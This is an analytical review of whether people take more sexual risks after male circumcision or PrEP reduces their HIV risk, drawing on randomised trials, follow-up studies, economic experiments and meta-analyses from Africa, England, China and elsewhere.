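Between 2002 and 2006, three teams randomly assigned men to immediate circumcision or a wait of about two years. *Randomized, Controlled Intervention Trial of Male Circumcision for Reduction of HIV Infection* (Auvert, Taljaard and colleagues, 2005) reported on the trial in Orange Farm, near Johannesburg. *Male circumcision for HIV prevention in young men in Kisumu, Kenya* (Bailey, Moses and colleagues, 2007) reported on the second, in a city where most men are Luo, who do not traditionally circumcise. *Male circumcision for HIV prevention in men in Rakai, Uganda* (Gray, Kigozi and colleagues, 2007) reported on the third, in a rural district. All three trials ended early because the benefit was already clear.

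| Trial | Men enrolled | HIV infections: circumcision group / control group | Reduction in risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange Farm | 3,274, aged 18–24 | 20 / 49 | 60% (32–76%) |
| Kisumu | 2,784, aged 18–24 | 22 / 47 | 53% (22–72%) |
| Rakai | 4,996, aged 15–49 | 22 / 45 | 51% (16–72%) |

These figures compare the groups as the investigators assigned them. The estimate for Kisumu rose to 60% when Bailey and colleagues adjusted for men who had not followed their assignment and excluded four men who had HIV at the start.

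Circumcision has no placebo, so every participant knew which group he was in, and the trials could detect risk compensation. The reductions in the table already include the effect of any compensation that occurred.

The clearest sign of riskier behaviour came from Orange Farm, where men in the circumcision group reported an average of 5.9 sexual contacts between months 4 and 12, compared with 5.0 in the control group. Between months 13 and 21, the averages were 7.5 and 6.4. The circumcision group also reported slightly riskier behaviour on most of the other four measures, but none of those differences was statistically significant.

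The extra contacts reduced the men's protection only slightly. When Auvert and colleagues adjusted for reported behaviour, the estimated reduction in HIV risk rose from 60% to 61%. A cruder calculation, which assumes that risk rises in proportion to the number of contacts, gives a somewhat larger effect. On that assumption, circumcision would have cut risk by about 66% without the 17% or 18% excess in contacts, so behaviour offset roughly 9% of the benefit.

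In Kisumu, both groups became more careful during the trial, but the control group improved more. At the start, 63% of each group reported unprotected sex in the previous six months. After two years, 51% of the circumcision group and 46% of the control group did. Consistent condom use rose from 22% to 36% in the circumcision group and from 21% to 41% in the control group.

The control group shows how the circumcised men would have behaved without the operation, so a smaller improvement among the circumcised men can be risk compensation even if nobody takes more risks than before. Bailey and colleagues conclude that compensation did not occur, because the gap between the groups came from safer behaviour among the controls and not from riskier behaviour among the circumcised, but this reason does not rule it out.

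They also suggest that the controls may have taken more care because they had come to see being uncircumcised as dangerous. This explanation is harder to dismiss, and if it is right, the control group no longer shows how men behave when nothing has changed. The gap may also be due to chance. Bailey and colleagues tested five behaviours without correcting for the number of tests, and because the trial ended early, only about half the men had reached the two-year visit. If the gap was real and risk rose in proportion to the share of men having unprotected sex, compensation again offset about 9% of the benefit.

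The Rakai results give even less support to the prediction. Six months after enrolment, 45% of the sexually active men in the circumcision group were using no condoms, compared with 52% of the controls. At one and two years, the groups reported similar condom use and similar numbers of partners. The controls more often drank alcohol with sex. Gray and colleagues acknowledge that the trial's intensive health education may have prevented compensation.

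### A more detailed assessment in Kisumu

Five questions about behaviour could easily miss something, so Mattson, Campbell and colleagues (2008), in *Risk Compensation Is Not Associated with Male Circumcision in Kisumu, Kenya*, invited men from the Kisumu trial to longer interviews in a separate building, and 1,319 agreed. The interviewers went through each man's relationships over the previous six months, up to 12 partners. They asked about condom use, payment for sex, how long he had known each woman, and whether he thought she had other partners. Mattson and colleagues used the answers to calculate a risk score based on 18 behaviours. Men with a newly diagnosed STI had higher scores, which suggests that the score reflected real risk.

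Risky sexual behaviour fell by similar amounts in both groups. Over the year, the share of men with two or more partners in the previous six months dropped from 51% to 37% among circumcised men and from 53% to 39% among controls. None of the 18 behaviours differed significantly between the groups at any visit. Among sexually active men, the change in the score after a year was 3% less favourable in the circumcision group, with an interval from 2% more favourable to 7% less favourable.

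The laboratory results are less precise. Six months after the start, 6% of the circumcised men and 3% of the controls had a new infection with gonorrhoea, chlamydia or trichomoniasis. This difference could reflect compensation, but the men assigned to circumcision also had more infections at the start (10% compared with 7%), and some may have been reinfected by an untreated partner. At 12 months the figures were 2% and 3%. Across both visits, the circumcised men had 1.25 times the odds of infection after adjustment (interval 0.79 to 2.00), so these tests alone cannot exclude a doubling of the odds.

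Mattson and colleagues also asked the men whether they thought circumcision reduced the risk of HIV. The trial staff had told them that the evidence was inconclusive, but 57% of the circumcised men believed it was protective at the start, and 75% did a year later. The figures for the controls were almost identical. Since most of the circumcised men believed the operation protected them, doubt about it cannot fully explain why they behaved like the controls. Men who held this belief also did not have higher risk scores than men who did not.

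But the assessment covered only one year, and the differences in condom use in the main Kisumu trial became significant only at two years. The men also received HIV tests and individual advice throughout.

### Rakai after the trial

Kong, Kigozi and colleagues (2012), in *Assessment of Changes in Risk Behaviors During 3 Years of Posttrial Follow-up*, began with 2,137 participants who were still uncircumcised and free of HIV when the Rakai trial closed. By then the results had been widely publicised in Rakai, so the men had good reason to trust the operation, and the programme offered it to them free. About three years later, Kong and colleagues interviewed 1,597 of them again, of whom 1,297 (81%) had chosen circumcision.

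Condom use fell in both groups. Among the circumcised men, it fell by 9.2 percentage points with all partners and by 7.0 points with partners outside marriage. Among the men who remained uncircumcised, the corresponding falls were 12.4 and 13.5 points. Neither difference between the groups was statistically significant. Many men in both groups had married in the meantime, which may account for part of the fall in condom use with all partners.

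Condom use fell among the circumcised men, who knew the operation protected them against HIV, but it also fell among the uncircumcised men. Something else may have reduced condom use, and circumcision is not needed to explain the decline. Without the uncircumcised men for comparison, the decline would have looked like a clear case of risk compensation.

The men had chosen whether to be circumcised, so selection may have biased the comparison. But the two groups had reported similar sexual behaviour before any of them were circumcised, and Kong and colleagues compared the changes from that starting point. A greater weakness is that only 300 uncircumcised men remained in the comparison. Hollander (2012), in a digest for the Guttmacher Institute, a reproductive health research organisation, adds that an assessment made a year or more after the operation might miss compensation that appeared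 soon after it.

The men's views of their own risk also weaken these results as evidence against risk compensation. The share who thought it likely that they had been exposed to HIV rose by 24.5 percentage points among the circumcised men and by 27.8 points among the others. There is little sign that the operation made these men feel safer, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what men do when circumcision does make them feel safer.

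### Kenya's public programme

Critics could object that the trials were bound to find little risk compensation. The investigators told participants that the benefit was unproven, gave them free condoms and advised them repeatedly on avoiding HIV. An ordinary clinic would promote the operation as effective and spend much less time with each man.

A study of Kenya's national circumcision programme answers much of this objection. FHI 360's *Assessing Sexual Health Attitudes and Behaviors after Male Circumcision*, a brief from a non-profit health organisation that worked with the programme, summarises the results. The researchers began recruiting in late 2008, when the service was opening in the Nyanza region and the results of all three trials were already out. They compared 1,588 men who chose circumcision with 1,598 who did not, and questioned them every six months for two years. Most of the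 questioning was by computer or on paper, which may have made risky behaviour easier to admit than in face-to-face interviews.

In this study, circumcision did make men feel safer. The share of circumcised men who rated their chance of getting HIV as moderate or great fell from about 30% to 14%, compared with a fall from 24% to 21% among uncircumcised men.

Even so, the circumcised men did not start to take more risks than the others. Sexual activity increased equally in both groups, mainly among men under 25. Other risky behaviours became less common in both, especially casual sex, paying for sex and having several partners. The proportion who used a condom the last time they had sex rose by 30% among the circumcised men and by 6% among the uncircumcised.

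The study is stronger evidence against the objection about doubt than against the objection about counselling. Staff encouraged everyone to attend HIV testing and counselling, according to UIC Today's *Circumcision does not promote risky behavior by African men*, a university news release. Men who had the operation also received advice as part of the service, so the effect of surgery alone can't be separated from the effect of the advice. For a health ministry deciding whether to run such a programme, the combined effect is the more useful figure.

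Selection may also partly explain the good result, because the men who chose circumcision were initially more worried about HIV than those who declined it. A man worried enough to have surgery might have started using condoms more anyway, and doing so would itself give him a reason to feel safer. The large rise in condom use is therefore not good evidence that circumcision makes men more careful. However, these men became much less worried without becoming less careful than the others, which is some evidence against risk compensation.

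The brief's findings about women are less reassuring. The researchers interviewed 171 partners of recently circumcised men. Of these women, 84% thought they had little or no chance of catching HIV, and 38% of that group gave their partner's circumcision as a reason. Women were also more likely than men to agree that circumcision made condoms less necessary. The trials had shown that circumcision protects men, so a woman whose partner has HIV would be wrong to rely on it. Kong and colleagues cite simulations in which modest risk compensation by men increases infections among women. However, the researchers interviewed the women only once, so they could not tell whether the women's views or behaviour had changed.

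### Does believing in the protection change behaviour?

Circumcision can change a man's sex life in ways unrelated to HIV, so comparing circumcised with uncircumcised men does not fully isolate the effect of feeling protected on sexual behavior. Economists have tried to measure that effect separately.

In "Is Sex Like Driving?", published in 2014, Nicholas Wilson, Wentao Xiong and Christine Mattson used data from the Kisumu trial to test whether the effect of circumcision on men's behaviour depended on whether they thought it reduced the risk of HIV. They could test this because the trial had assigned circumcision at random and the interviews had recorded each man's belief. If men compensate, circumcision should have increased risky behaviour more among those who thought it protected them.

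They found the opposite. The part of the response that came from belief appeared to reduce risky sex, while another part, which did not depend on belief, increased it. Mattson and colleagues' earlier comparison could not have shown this because it pooled believers from both groups, and men in the control group who believe circumcision protects against HIV have no new protection to respond to.

Two opposing effects might explain why the trials found so little difference overall. If both effects exist, an increase in sexual contacts like the one at Orange Farm need not be risk compensation, since men might have more sex after circumcision for reasons unrelated to safety. But the men's beliefs were not randomly assigned, which weakens the analysis. Men who believed in the operation may have differed from the rest in education or attitude to health, and might have responded differently to any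 medical intervention.

In "Responding to Risk" (2016), Susan Godlonton, Alister Munthali and Rebecca Thornton avoided that problem by randomising information instead of surgery. Their experiment included about 1,200 men in rural Malawi, some circumcised and some not. They told a randomly chosen group that circumcision lowers the risk of catching HIV, and looked at the men's behaviour a year later. Circumcised men who were told this learned that they already had some protection, while uncircumcised men learned that their risk was higher than it would be if they were circumcised.

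The circumcised men who heard the news took no more risks than the circumcised men who did not, and the uncircumcised men who heard it had safer sex. The first result is the most direct evidence against compensation in the circumcision literature, because the men were already circumcised and only the information differed. The second result supports the second explanation for the gap in Kisumu, where the uncircumcised controls improved more than the circumcised men. If news about circumcision makes uncircumcised men more careful, the groups in a trial can differ even though the circumcised men have not compensated.

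### The fatalism hypothesis

Wilson, Xiong and Mattson suggest that circumcision may have made men who believed it protects against HIV more careful by reducing their fatalism. A man who thinks he will almost certainly get HIV has little reason to avoid one more risk, but he has more reason to be careful if the operation persuades him that he may escape infection.

The arithmetic of repeated exposure shows when this could happen. Suppose a man believes that each exposure carries a chance *p* of infection, and that he cannot avoid *n* exposures, perhaps because he suspects that his wife has HIV. One further exposure then increases his overall chance of infection by

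*p*(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

The second factor is his chance of still being uninfected after the exposures he cannot avoid. If he thinks *p* is 20% and *n* is 20, he puts his chance of infection at about 99%, and one more exposure adds only 0.2 percentage points. Suppose he then has an operation that he believes cuts *p* by 60%, to 8%. He now puts his chance of infection at 81%, but one more exposure adds 1.5 points, more than six times as much as before.

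The effect reverses for a man who starts with a low estimate. If he puts the risk at 1 in 1,000 per exposure and expects 100 exposures, the operation reduces the added chance of infection from one more exposure from about 0.09 percentage points to 0.04, so he has less reason to be careful. The turning point is *p* = 1/(*n* + 1), or about 5% for a man who expects 20 unavoidable exposures. Lower perceived risk can therefore encourage caution only in people who start with a very high estimate.

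Such pessimism makes some sense where HIV is common and people greatly overestimate how easily it spreads. Jason Kerwin's "Scared Straight or Scared to Death?" tested the hypothesis in southern Malawi, where both conditions held. Kerwin told a randomly chosen group the true risk of transmission, which was much lower than most of them had thought. The standard theory of risk compensation predicted that they would take more risks, but if fatalism was widespread, many would take fewer.

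On average, people took more risks after learning that the danger was smaller than they had believed. But those whose initial estimates of the danger were highest took fewer risks, as the fatalism hypothesis predicts. Kerwin's results therefore suggest that a minority of people are fatalistic, while most compensate to some extent.

Fatalism is a doubtful explanation for the circumcision results as a whole. In Kenya's programme, only about 30% of the men who chose circumcision had rated their risk as moderate or higher beforehand, which means few of them can have thought infection was almost inevitable. Fatalism might still explain the results for the believers in Kisumu if they were unusually pessimistic.

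Kerwin's experiment also shows that sexual behaviour in this part of Africa responds to beliefs about HIV, at least when people learn that they have greatly overestimated the danger. A general lack of response therefore cannot explain the results of the other studies. The news that circumcision protects was a smaller correction, and the programmes warned that the protection was partial. This may be why circumcised men did not react in the same way, although none of these experiments tested the effect of the warning separately.

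### Later surveys and meta-analyses

Selection also shows up in national surveys. *A comparison of sexual risk behaviours and HIV seroprevalence* uses surveys from Uganda in 2004 and 2011. Circumcised men reported more risky behaviour than uncircumcised men in both years. Uganda began publicising circumcision's protection against HIV only in 2007, so the gap in 2004 can hardly have been a response to that publicity.

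A general survey in Rakai between 2006 and 2011 is more informative because it covers men who were circumcised through the public service. The Guttmacher Institute reports that men who had accepted circumcision later described sexual behaviour similar to that of men who had not, and that they had a 40% lower prevalence of genital ulcers. But follow-up in ordinary services can be difficult. *Voluntary medical male circumcision (VMMC) for prevention of heterosexual transmission of HIV* reports that only 233 of 496 men in Soweto completed a 12-month study, and the men who stay in touch with a clinic may well be more careful.

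In a 2021 meta-analysis in *The Lancet Global Health*, Gao and colleagues found no overall association between circumcision and either condomless sex or having several partners. Much of the underlying research was observational, so the result is weaker evidence than the randomised trials and the Malawi information experiment.

HIV infection rates provide a check on risk compensation that does not rely on self-reports. *Impact of male circumcision on risk of HIV infection in men* (2020) pools the three trials and estimates that circumcised men had a 59% lower risk of HIV than the controls (relative risk 0.41, interval 0.30 to 0.56). This estimate already includes the effect of any compensation during the trials. In Rakai, the protection does not seem to have weakened after men learned that circumcision worked. Gray, Kigozi and colleagues (2012) followed the participants after the trial in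 *The effectiveness of male circumcision for HIV prevention*. Thomas reports in a digest of their paper that circumcision was at least as effective in those years as during the trial, although differences in behaviour might still emerge later.

Men in a public programme would lose the entire 59% reduction only if their exposure rose by about 144% more than it did among men in the trials. Even if the true reduction were 44%, the low end of the interval, their exposure would have to rise by 79% more. The largest increases reported in the trials were below 20%.

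## PrEP in randomised trials

Unlike circumcision, which protects a man for life after one operation, PrEP works only while a person keeps taking it. The usual tablet, Truvada, combines two HIV drugs, tenofovir and emtricitabine. Both block the enzyme that HIV uses to copy its genes into DNA, so the virus cannot establish an infection in cells that already contain enough of the drugs. Most people take one tablet a day. In on-demand dosing, they take two tablets 2 to 24 hours before sex, then one on each of the next two days.

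PrEP is much less protective when people skip tablets. In iPrEx, a trial in men who have sex with men and transgender women, participants assigned to the drug had a 44% lower risk of HIV than those assigned to placebo. Marcus, Glidden and colleagues (2013), in *No Evidence of Sexual Risk Compensation in the iPrEx Trial*, cite a 92% reduction among participants with detectable drug in their blood, and a modelling estimate of 96–99% for people with the drug levels that daily tablets produce. However, the trial did not randomise how consistently participants took their tablets, and those who took them may also have differed in their sexual behaviour.

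*Oral pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP) to prevent HIV* (O Murchu, Marshall and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 15 randomised trials with 25,051 participants. Adherence, the share of participants taking the drug, ranged from 25% to 88% in blood tests. The table gives rate ratios, meaning the rate of HIV infection with PrEP divided by the rate without it. The last column shows how much of each benefit a 30% rise in exposure would offset, based on the earlier formula.

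| Participants and adherence | Trials | Rate ratio (95% interval) | Offset from a 30% rise in exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men who have sex with men, 80% or more | 3 | 0.14 (0.06–0.35) | 5% |
| Couples in which one partner has HIV, 80% or more | 2 | 0.25 (0.14–0.46) | 10% |
| Heterosexual men and women, 80% or more | 1 | 0.39 (0.18–0.83) | 19% |
| Men who have sex with men, under 80% | 3 | 0.55 (0.37–0.81) | 37% |
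| Heterosexual women, under 80% | 3 | 1.03 (0.75–1.43) | No benefit to offset |

Risk compensation is therefore most dangerous among people who feel protected but take few tablets. If the women in the last row had also stopped using condoms because they trusted PrEP, they would have been at greater risk than before.

### iPrEx and the effect of belief

Comparing the two arms of a placebo-controlled trial cannot reveal risk compensation, so Marcus and colleagues compared participants by the treatment they thought they were receiving. The trial enrolled 2,499 people in Peru, Ecuador, South Africa, Brazil, Thailand and the United States. When staff asked them after 12 weeks, 25% of those who answered thought they had the drug, 10% thought they had the placebo, and 65% did not know. People in both arms gave similar answers.

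The analysis focused on receptive anal sex without a condom, the behaviour most strongly linked to HIV infection in the trial. Among participants who had reported none in the three months before screening, 236 later believed they had the drug and 88 believed they had the placebo. Those who believed they had the drug were 0.9 times as likely as those who believed they had the placebo to report such sex during the trial (interval 0.6 to 1.4). There is no sign of risk compensation in this estimate, but the interval includes increases of up to 40%.

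Most participants were already having receptive sex without condoms when they joined. Among them, those who believed they had the drug were 0.8 times as likely to stop (interval 0.6 to 1.2). Risk compensation would produce a difference in this direction, but so could chance. This measure also records only whether a person had any such sex, so it would miss an increase from one occasion to twenty. The average number of receptive partners fell during the trial whichever treatment people thought they had, and condom use with those partners rose, which makes a large undetected increase less likely.

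Marcus and colleagues also followed participants after they stopped taking the tablets. Anyone who had been taking extra risks because they felt protected should then have become more careful. The share reporting receptive sex without a condom fell from 26.4% to 22.5% over the next eight weeks, but people who thought they had been taking the drug were no more likely to cut back than those who thought they had been taking the placebo.

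Participants who came to believe they had the drug reported an average of 12.8 receptive partners in the three months before the trial, compared with 7.7 among those who came to believe they had the placebo. Researchers who surveyed participants only during the trial could have mistaken this difference for risk compensation. Marcus and colleagues suggest that the behaviour may have led to the belief, since people who take many risks may find it comforting to think they are protected.

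### Syphilis and new HIV infections in iPrEx

Laboratory tests supported the participants' reports of safer behaviour. At enrolment, 0.4% of participants had acute HIV, an infection so recent that the blood contains the virus but not yet antibodies. During follow-up, 0.06% had it in the drug arm and 0.1% in the placebo arm. The drug cannot explain the fall in the placebo arm. New syphilis infections fell from 6.3 per 100 person-years in the first year to 3.9 in the third among people on the drug, and from 5.6 to 3.9 among people on placebo. Syphilis rates did not differ by which treatment people believed they were receiving.

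Some of these declines may have been unrelated to the trial, since people may have joined during an unusually risky period. The syphilis figures also exclude repeat infections, so the people most likely to catch syphilis may have stopped being counted early.

Placebo recipients who believed they had the drug had no protection from it, so if they had taken more risks, they should have caught HIV more often. Their infection rate was 0.8 times that of placebo recipients who guessed correctly (interval 0.4 to 1.8). For those who also thought PrEP was highly effective, the ratio was 0.5 (interval 0.1 to 1.7). Neither estimate suggests risk compensation, but the second interval includes both a 90% reduction and a 70% increase.

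Only 177 participants, 8% of those who answered the question about their treatment, both believed they had the drug and rated it as highly effective. The trial had not yet reported that PrEP worked, and staff tried to discourage optimism about it. Marcus and colleagues argue that these 177 people better represent those who knowingly use PrEP. Among those in this group who had not been having receptive sex without condoms, the risk of starting was 0.8 times that of people who thought they had the placebo, but with an interval of 0.3 to 2.1. The trial did not measure how people behave once they know that PrEP works.

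### PROUD

In the PROUD trial in England, participants knew whether they were taking PrEP. *Pre-exposure prophylaxis to prevent the acquisition of HIV-1 infection (PROUD)* (McCormack, Dunn and colleagues, 2016) reports on 544 participants, nearly all gay or bisexual men, at 13 sexual health clinics. The researchers randomly assigned 275 to receive PrEP immediately and 269 to wait a year. To enrol, participants had to have had anal sex without a condom in the previous 90 days and to expect to do so again in the next 90. PROUD therefore provides little evidence about whether men who always use condoms would give them up.

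McCormack and colleagues had intended this as a pilot for a trial of 5,000 people, but infections were so common in the deferred group that the benefit soon became clear, and in October 2014 the clinics offered PrEP to everyone. Three people in the immediate group had caught HIV (1.2 per 100 person-years), compared with 20 in the deferred group (9.0 per 100 person-years), a reduction of 86% (90% confidence interval 64% to 96%). The deferred group's rate was this high even though doctors had prescribed its members 174 courses of post-exposure prophylaxis.

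The three men in the immediate group who caught HIV appear not to have been taking PrEP when they were infected. One tested positive after four weeks and had probably caught the virus before he started. Another had received no tablets since his first prescription, more than a year earlier. The third had last collected tablets, a 90-day supply, about nine months before he fell ill.

### What the 86% includes

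The 86% comes from counting infections in each group, so it already includes the effect of any change in behaviour, as do the reductions in the circumcision trials. Subtracting an allowance for risk compensation would count that effect twice.

If the men given PrEP had immediately doubled their exposure to HIV, this would have offset 7.5% of PrEP's benefit. Their risk was 14% of the deferred group's, so without the extra exposure it would have been 7%, and PrEP would have cut infections by 93% instead of 86%. At the low end of the interval, where PrEP cut infections by 64%, a doubling of exposure would have offset 22% of the benefit.

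PROUD's reduction in HIV infections was almost twice the 44% in iPrEx. McCormack and colleagues conclude that this refutes the concern that PrEP would work less well in ordinary practice, which seems right for men like those in the trial. But the result does not show that the men's behaviour stayed the same. McCormack and colleagues point out that people have less incentive to take a tablet that might be a placebo. Men who know their tablets are real may take them more reliably, and the extra protection could outweigh considerable extra risk-taking.

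### Partners and infections in PROUD

After a year, the two groups in PROUD did not differ significantly in their total number of anal sex partners over the previous 90 days (p = 0.57). But 21% of the immediate group reported receptive sex without a condom with ten or more partners, compared with 12% of the deferred group (p = 0.03 in a test for trend across all the categories of partner numbers). This difference suggests that some men were using condoms less or taking the receptive role more often, without having more partners overall.

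This evidence is weaker than the evidence on HIV because many men did not return their questionnaires. McCormack and colleagues had asked for monthly questionnaires and daily diaries, but too few came back to follow individual men's behaviour over time, so they relied on longer questionnaires at enrolment and one year. At one year, 212 people in the immediate group and 194 in the deferred group replied, about three quarters of those enrolled. If the percentages refer to everyone who replied, they represent about 45 men in the immediate group and 23 in the deferred group. Answers from the 138 people who did not reply could have widened or closed that gap. The HIV results covered more than 90% of the expected follow-up time.

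STI tests do not depend on the questionnaires. During follow-up, doctors diagnosed a bacterial STI in 57% of the immediate group and 50% of the deferred group. The immediate group averaged 4.2 screens, compared with 3.6 in the deferred group, because its members visited the clinics more regularly to collect tablets. After adjustment for the number of screens, the odds of an infection were 1.07 times as high in the immediate group, with a 90% interval of 0.78 to 1.46.

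Rectal gonorrhoea and chlamydia are the most relevant infections, because men usually catch them through receptive sex without a condom. After adjustment for the number of tests, the odds of infection were the same in both groups, but the 90% interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.72 to 1.38, so the results do not rule out a 38% increase in the odds. If some men had extra tests because they had taken more risks, this adjustment would have hidden part of a real increase.

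*The Context of Sexual Risk Behaviour* reports interviews with 41 participants that help explain how behaviour could change without a clear rise in infections. About half of those who had used PrEP described changing how they managed risk, and half said they had not. The researchers chose the interviewees to cover a range of behaviour, so these proportions may not apply to the whole trial.

Some men stopped using condoms with an HIV-positive partner whose treatment had already made the virus undetectable. This lowered their reported condom use but added little or no HIV risk. One man had never used condoms but had chosen partners who said they were HIV-negative. On PrEP he stopped worrying about their status, a change that a question about condom use would not detect. Others had less sex after starting PrEP, or could not tell whether the tablets had influenced them. Many of the interviews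 took place before the trial's results came out, and one man said he would probably abandon condoms if he learned that Truvada was completely effective.

### Sex workers in Dakar

Sex workers have a financial reason to compensate, because clients will pay more for sex without a condom. But Toh and colleagues found no fall in condom use in their trial in Senegal. About 67.5% of women had used condoms with all of their last three clients, and referral increased this share by 11.0 percentage points (interval 0.8 to 21.2). For the last client alone, the estimated increase was 3.3 points (interval −4.0 to 10.6).

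These results cover only 308 of the 500 women in the trial. Of the rest, 95 could not be traced or refused the final survey, and 97 said they no longer did sex work. The programme began almost a year late, which gave the women more time to move away or change jobs. Similar proportions dropped out of the two groups, which is reassuring, but the women who remained were not perfectly matched. In a survey before the trial, those in the immediate-referral group had reported 7.1 clients in a typical week, compared with 5.6 in the other group.

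Many women also did not follow their assignment. By the final survey, only 46% of the women referred immediately were taking PrEP, and 11% of the comparison group had already obtained it. Toh and colleagues calculate that the trial's power to detect the effect of PrEP use they had planned for was 24% for condom use with the last client and 62% for condom use with the last three clients. They also put the chance that the significant increase is in the wrong direction at only 0.3%.

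Despite that calculation, the 11 points may overstate the true effect, because a result from a study with low power usually has to be larger than the true effect to reach statistical significance. The 0.3% also does not account for inaccurate reporting. In the comparison group, estimated condom use with the last client was about 15.5 points lower in the list experiment, which conceals individual answers, than in direct questioning. This suggests that some women exaggerated their condom use when asked directly.

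The women referred for PrEP may have exaggerated their condom use more than the others did, because health workers advised PrEP users to keep using condoms and some may have wanted to appear to follow the advice. The list experiment and another indirect method both estimated that referral increased condom use, but the increases were generally smaller and not statistically significant. The researchers collected no STI test results that could show whether condom use had really increased.

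One secondary result points towards greater risk. Women who took PrEP because of the referral were 32 percentage points more likely to think that at least one of their last three clients had a high risk of HIV (interval 2.2 to 61.7). They may have accepted clients they would otherwise have refused, or become more aware of HIV. The effect was not significant when Toh and colleagues used the full scale of perceived risk instead of splitting it into two categories, so it is weak evidence for either explanation.

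The women's beliefs about HIV risk may have given them a reason to keep using condoms. In the survey of 97 PrEP users, 38% thought they would be very unlikely to catch HIV from sex with an infected person if they used PrEP alone, compared with 91% if they also used a condom. They might see less benefit in adding condoms if they came to trust PrEP more.

### Western China

A trial in western China found signs of riskier behaviour, but these are harder to interpret. Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Tenofovir to Prevent HIV Infection in Western China*, followed 1,914 men who have sex with men between 2013 and 2016. They randomly assigned the men to daily tenofovir, tenofovir around the time of sex, or no drug. The men knew which group they were in, and all of them received condoms and health education. The tablets did not contain emtricitabine, unlike the PrEP in iPrEx and PROUD.

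Tenofovir gave no clear protection overall. The rate of HIV infection in the daily group was 0.93 times the rate in the untreated men (interval 0.58 to 1.51), and the rate in the group taking tablets around sex was 0.83 times that of the untreated men (0.52 to 1.31). Adherence averaged 57% in the daily group and 77% in the other. Men who took at least 80% of their tablets had a 53% lower rate of infection than the untreated men, but they may also have been more careful in other ways.

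Tao and colleagues report "sexual behavioral disinhibition" during the trial. The number of partners fell at first in all three groups and later rose. The men taking tenofovir daily reported the most sexual acts and the untreated men the fewest. Condom use increased over time, but was highest among the untreated men and lowest among those who took tablets around the time of sex.

As in the Kisumu trial, rising condom use does not rule out risk compensation. However, Tao and colleagues show the differences only in a graph and report no statistical test of them. They also estimated missing answers about partners, sexual acts and condoms, and many men dropped out. They suggest that overconfidence in PrEP and changing social norms may explain the behaviour, but did not test either explanation.

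The paper also reports its main results inconsistently. The numbers of infections and the infection rates imply about 5,300 person-years of follow-up, but the paper gives a total of 3,513.5. Among men with good adherence, it attributes a 62% reduction to daily tablets in one place and to tablets taken around the time of sex in another. The behavioural differences are worth testing in another trial, but this one provides little evidence that PrEP caused them.

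If the differences were real, they would matter more in this trial than in PROUD. Tenofovir reduced infections so little here that even a modest increase in exposure could have cancelled much of its benefit.

### Reviews of behaviour across the trials

O Murchu and colleagues could pool the trials' HIV results but not their results on behaviour, because the trials defined behaviour differently and measured it at different times. *Efficacy and Safety of Oral TDF-Based Pre-exposure Prophylaxis*, a meta-analysis of studies in men who have sex with men, had the same problem and described risk behaviour only in words. The reviews therefore provide no pooled estimate of risk compensation to compare with the estimates for HIV.

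O Murchu and colleagues report mostly reassuring results. Condom use stayed the same over time in four trials and rose in four. The number of partners did not change in six trials, fell slightly in four and rose in one, where participants may have under-reported their partners at the start. No trial reported an increase in STIs or a difference in STI diagnoses between its groups.

But most of these trials were poorly suited to detecting risk compensation, as O Murchu and colleagues acknowledge. Twelve of the 15 were placebo-controlled, and two others gave PrEP to every group. Only PROUD compared people who knew they were taking PrEP with people who knew they were not. The review's search ended in July 2020, before the trials in Dakar and western China reported their results. Almost all of its reassuring evidence that bears directly on risk compensation therefore comes from PROUD, which had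 544 participants.

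## PrEP in routine use: less condom use, fewer HIV infections

Once doctors began prescribing PrEP outside trials, many gay and bisexual men who took it used condoms less, and in several studies they caught chlamydia more often. In Australia, where men took up PrEP unusually quickly, condoms went from the most common protection in casual sex to one that few men relied on, while HIV diagnoses fell.

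Unlike participants in the placebo-controlled trials, these men knew that their tablets were real and effective. But almost none of the studies assigned PrEP at random. Most compare people before and after they started taking it, so a change may have other causes.

### Infections before and after starting PrEP

*Effects of Pre-exposure Prophylaxis for the Prevention of Human Immunodeficiency Virus Infection* (Traeger, Schroeder and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 17 open-label studies of men who have sex with men and transgender women. Sixteen were observational and the other was PROUD. Eight, with 4,388 participants, had usable figures on STIs. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means higher odds of infection with PrEP.

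| Infection | Studies | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Any STI | 8 | 1.24 (0.99–1.54) |
| Any rectal STI | 6 | 1.39 (1.03–1.87) |
| Rectal chlamydia | 4 | 1.59 (1.19–2.13) |
| Gonorrhoea, any site | 5 | 1.13 (0.78–1.64) |
| Syphilis | 6 | 1.12 (0.86–1.47) |

The clearest increase is in rectal chlamydia, as we would expect if men were having more receptive sex without condoms. For all STIs combined, the confidence interval just includes no change.

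The increase in STIs was larger in later studies. The odds ratio for any STI was 1.05 in studies that finished before 2016 and 1.47 in those that continued into 2016 or later. Traeger and colleagues suggest that men had come to trust PrEP more. That fits the theory of risk compensation, but there were only four studies in each group and the confidence intervals overlap.

Thirteen studies collected data on sexual behaviour, but their measures differed too much to combine. None found a significant rise in the share of men who had any condomless sex, probably because so many already did. Condom use fell mostly among men who had used condoms some of the time. At a public clinic in Seattle, the share who never used condoms rose from 10% to 24% in nine months. In San Francisco, the health provider Kaiser Permanente surveyed 188 PrEP users after six months and found that 41% were using condoms less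 and 3% were using them more. The number of partners had changed for fewer of them, rising for 11% and falling for 15%.

*Reviewing PrEP's Effect on STI Incidence*, a later review by Kumar, Haderxhanaj and Spicknall, three researchers working with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, found a similar pattern. The rate of condomless sex rose in all four studies that measured it, and more than doubled in one. But men reported significantly fewer partners in three of the seven studies that counted them, and no study found a significant increase. Men seem to have substituted PrEP for condoms, with little sign that they sought more partners. All the studies provided counselling, which may have limited both condomless sex and the number of partners.

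Before-and-after comparisons can err in either direction. American guidelines recommend PrEP to men who have recently had an STI, among others, so some men start it after an unusually risky period and would have had fewer infections afterwards anyway. But if an infection is becoming more common in a city, PrEP users will catch more of it even if they behave as before. Comparing PrEP users with other men can be much more misleading. Traeger and colleagues describe an earlier meta-analysis in which men in PrEP studies were 11 to 45 times as likely to be diagnosed with an STI as men in other cohorts. Most of that gap must be due to selection, since no before-and-after study found anything close to it.

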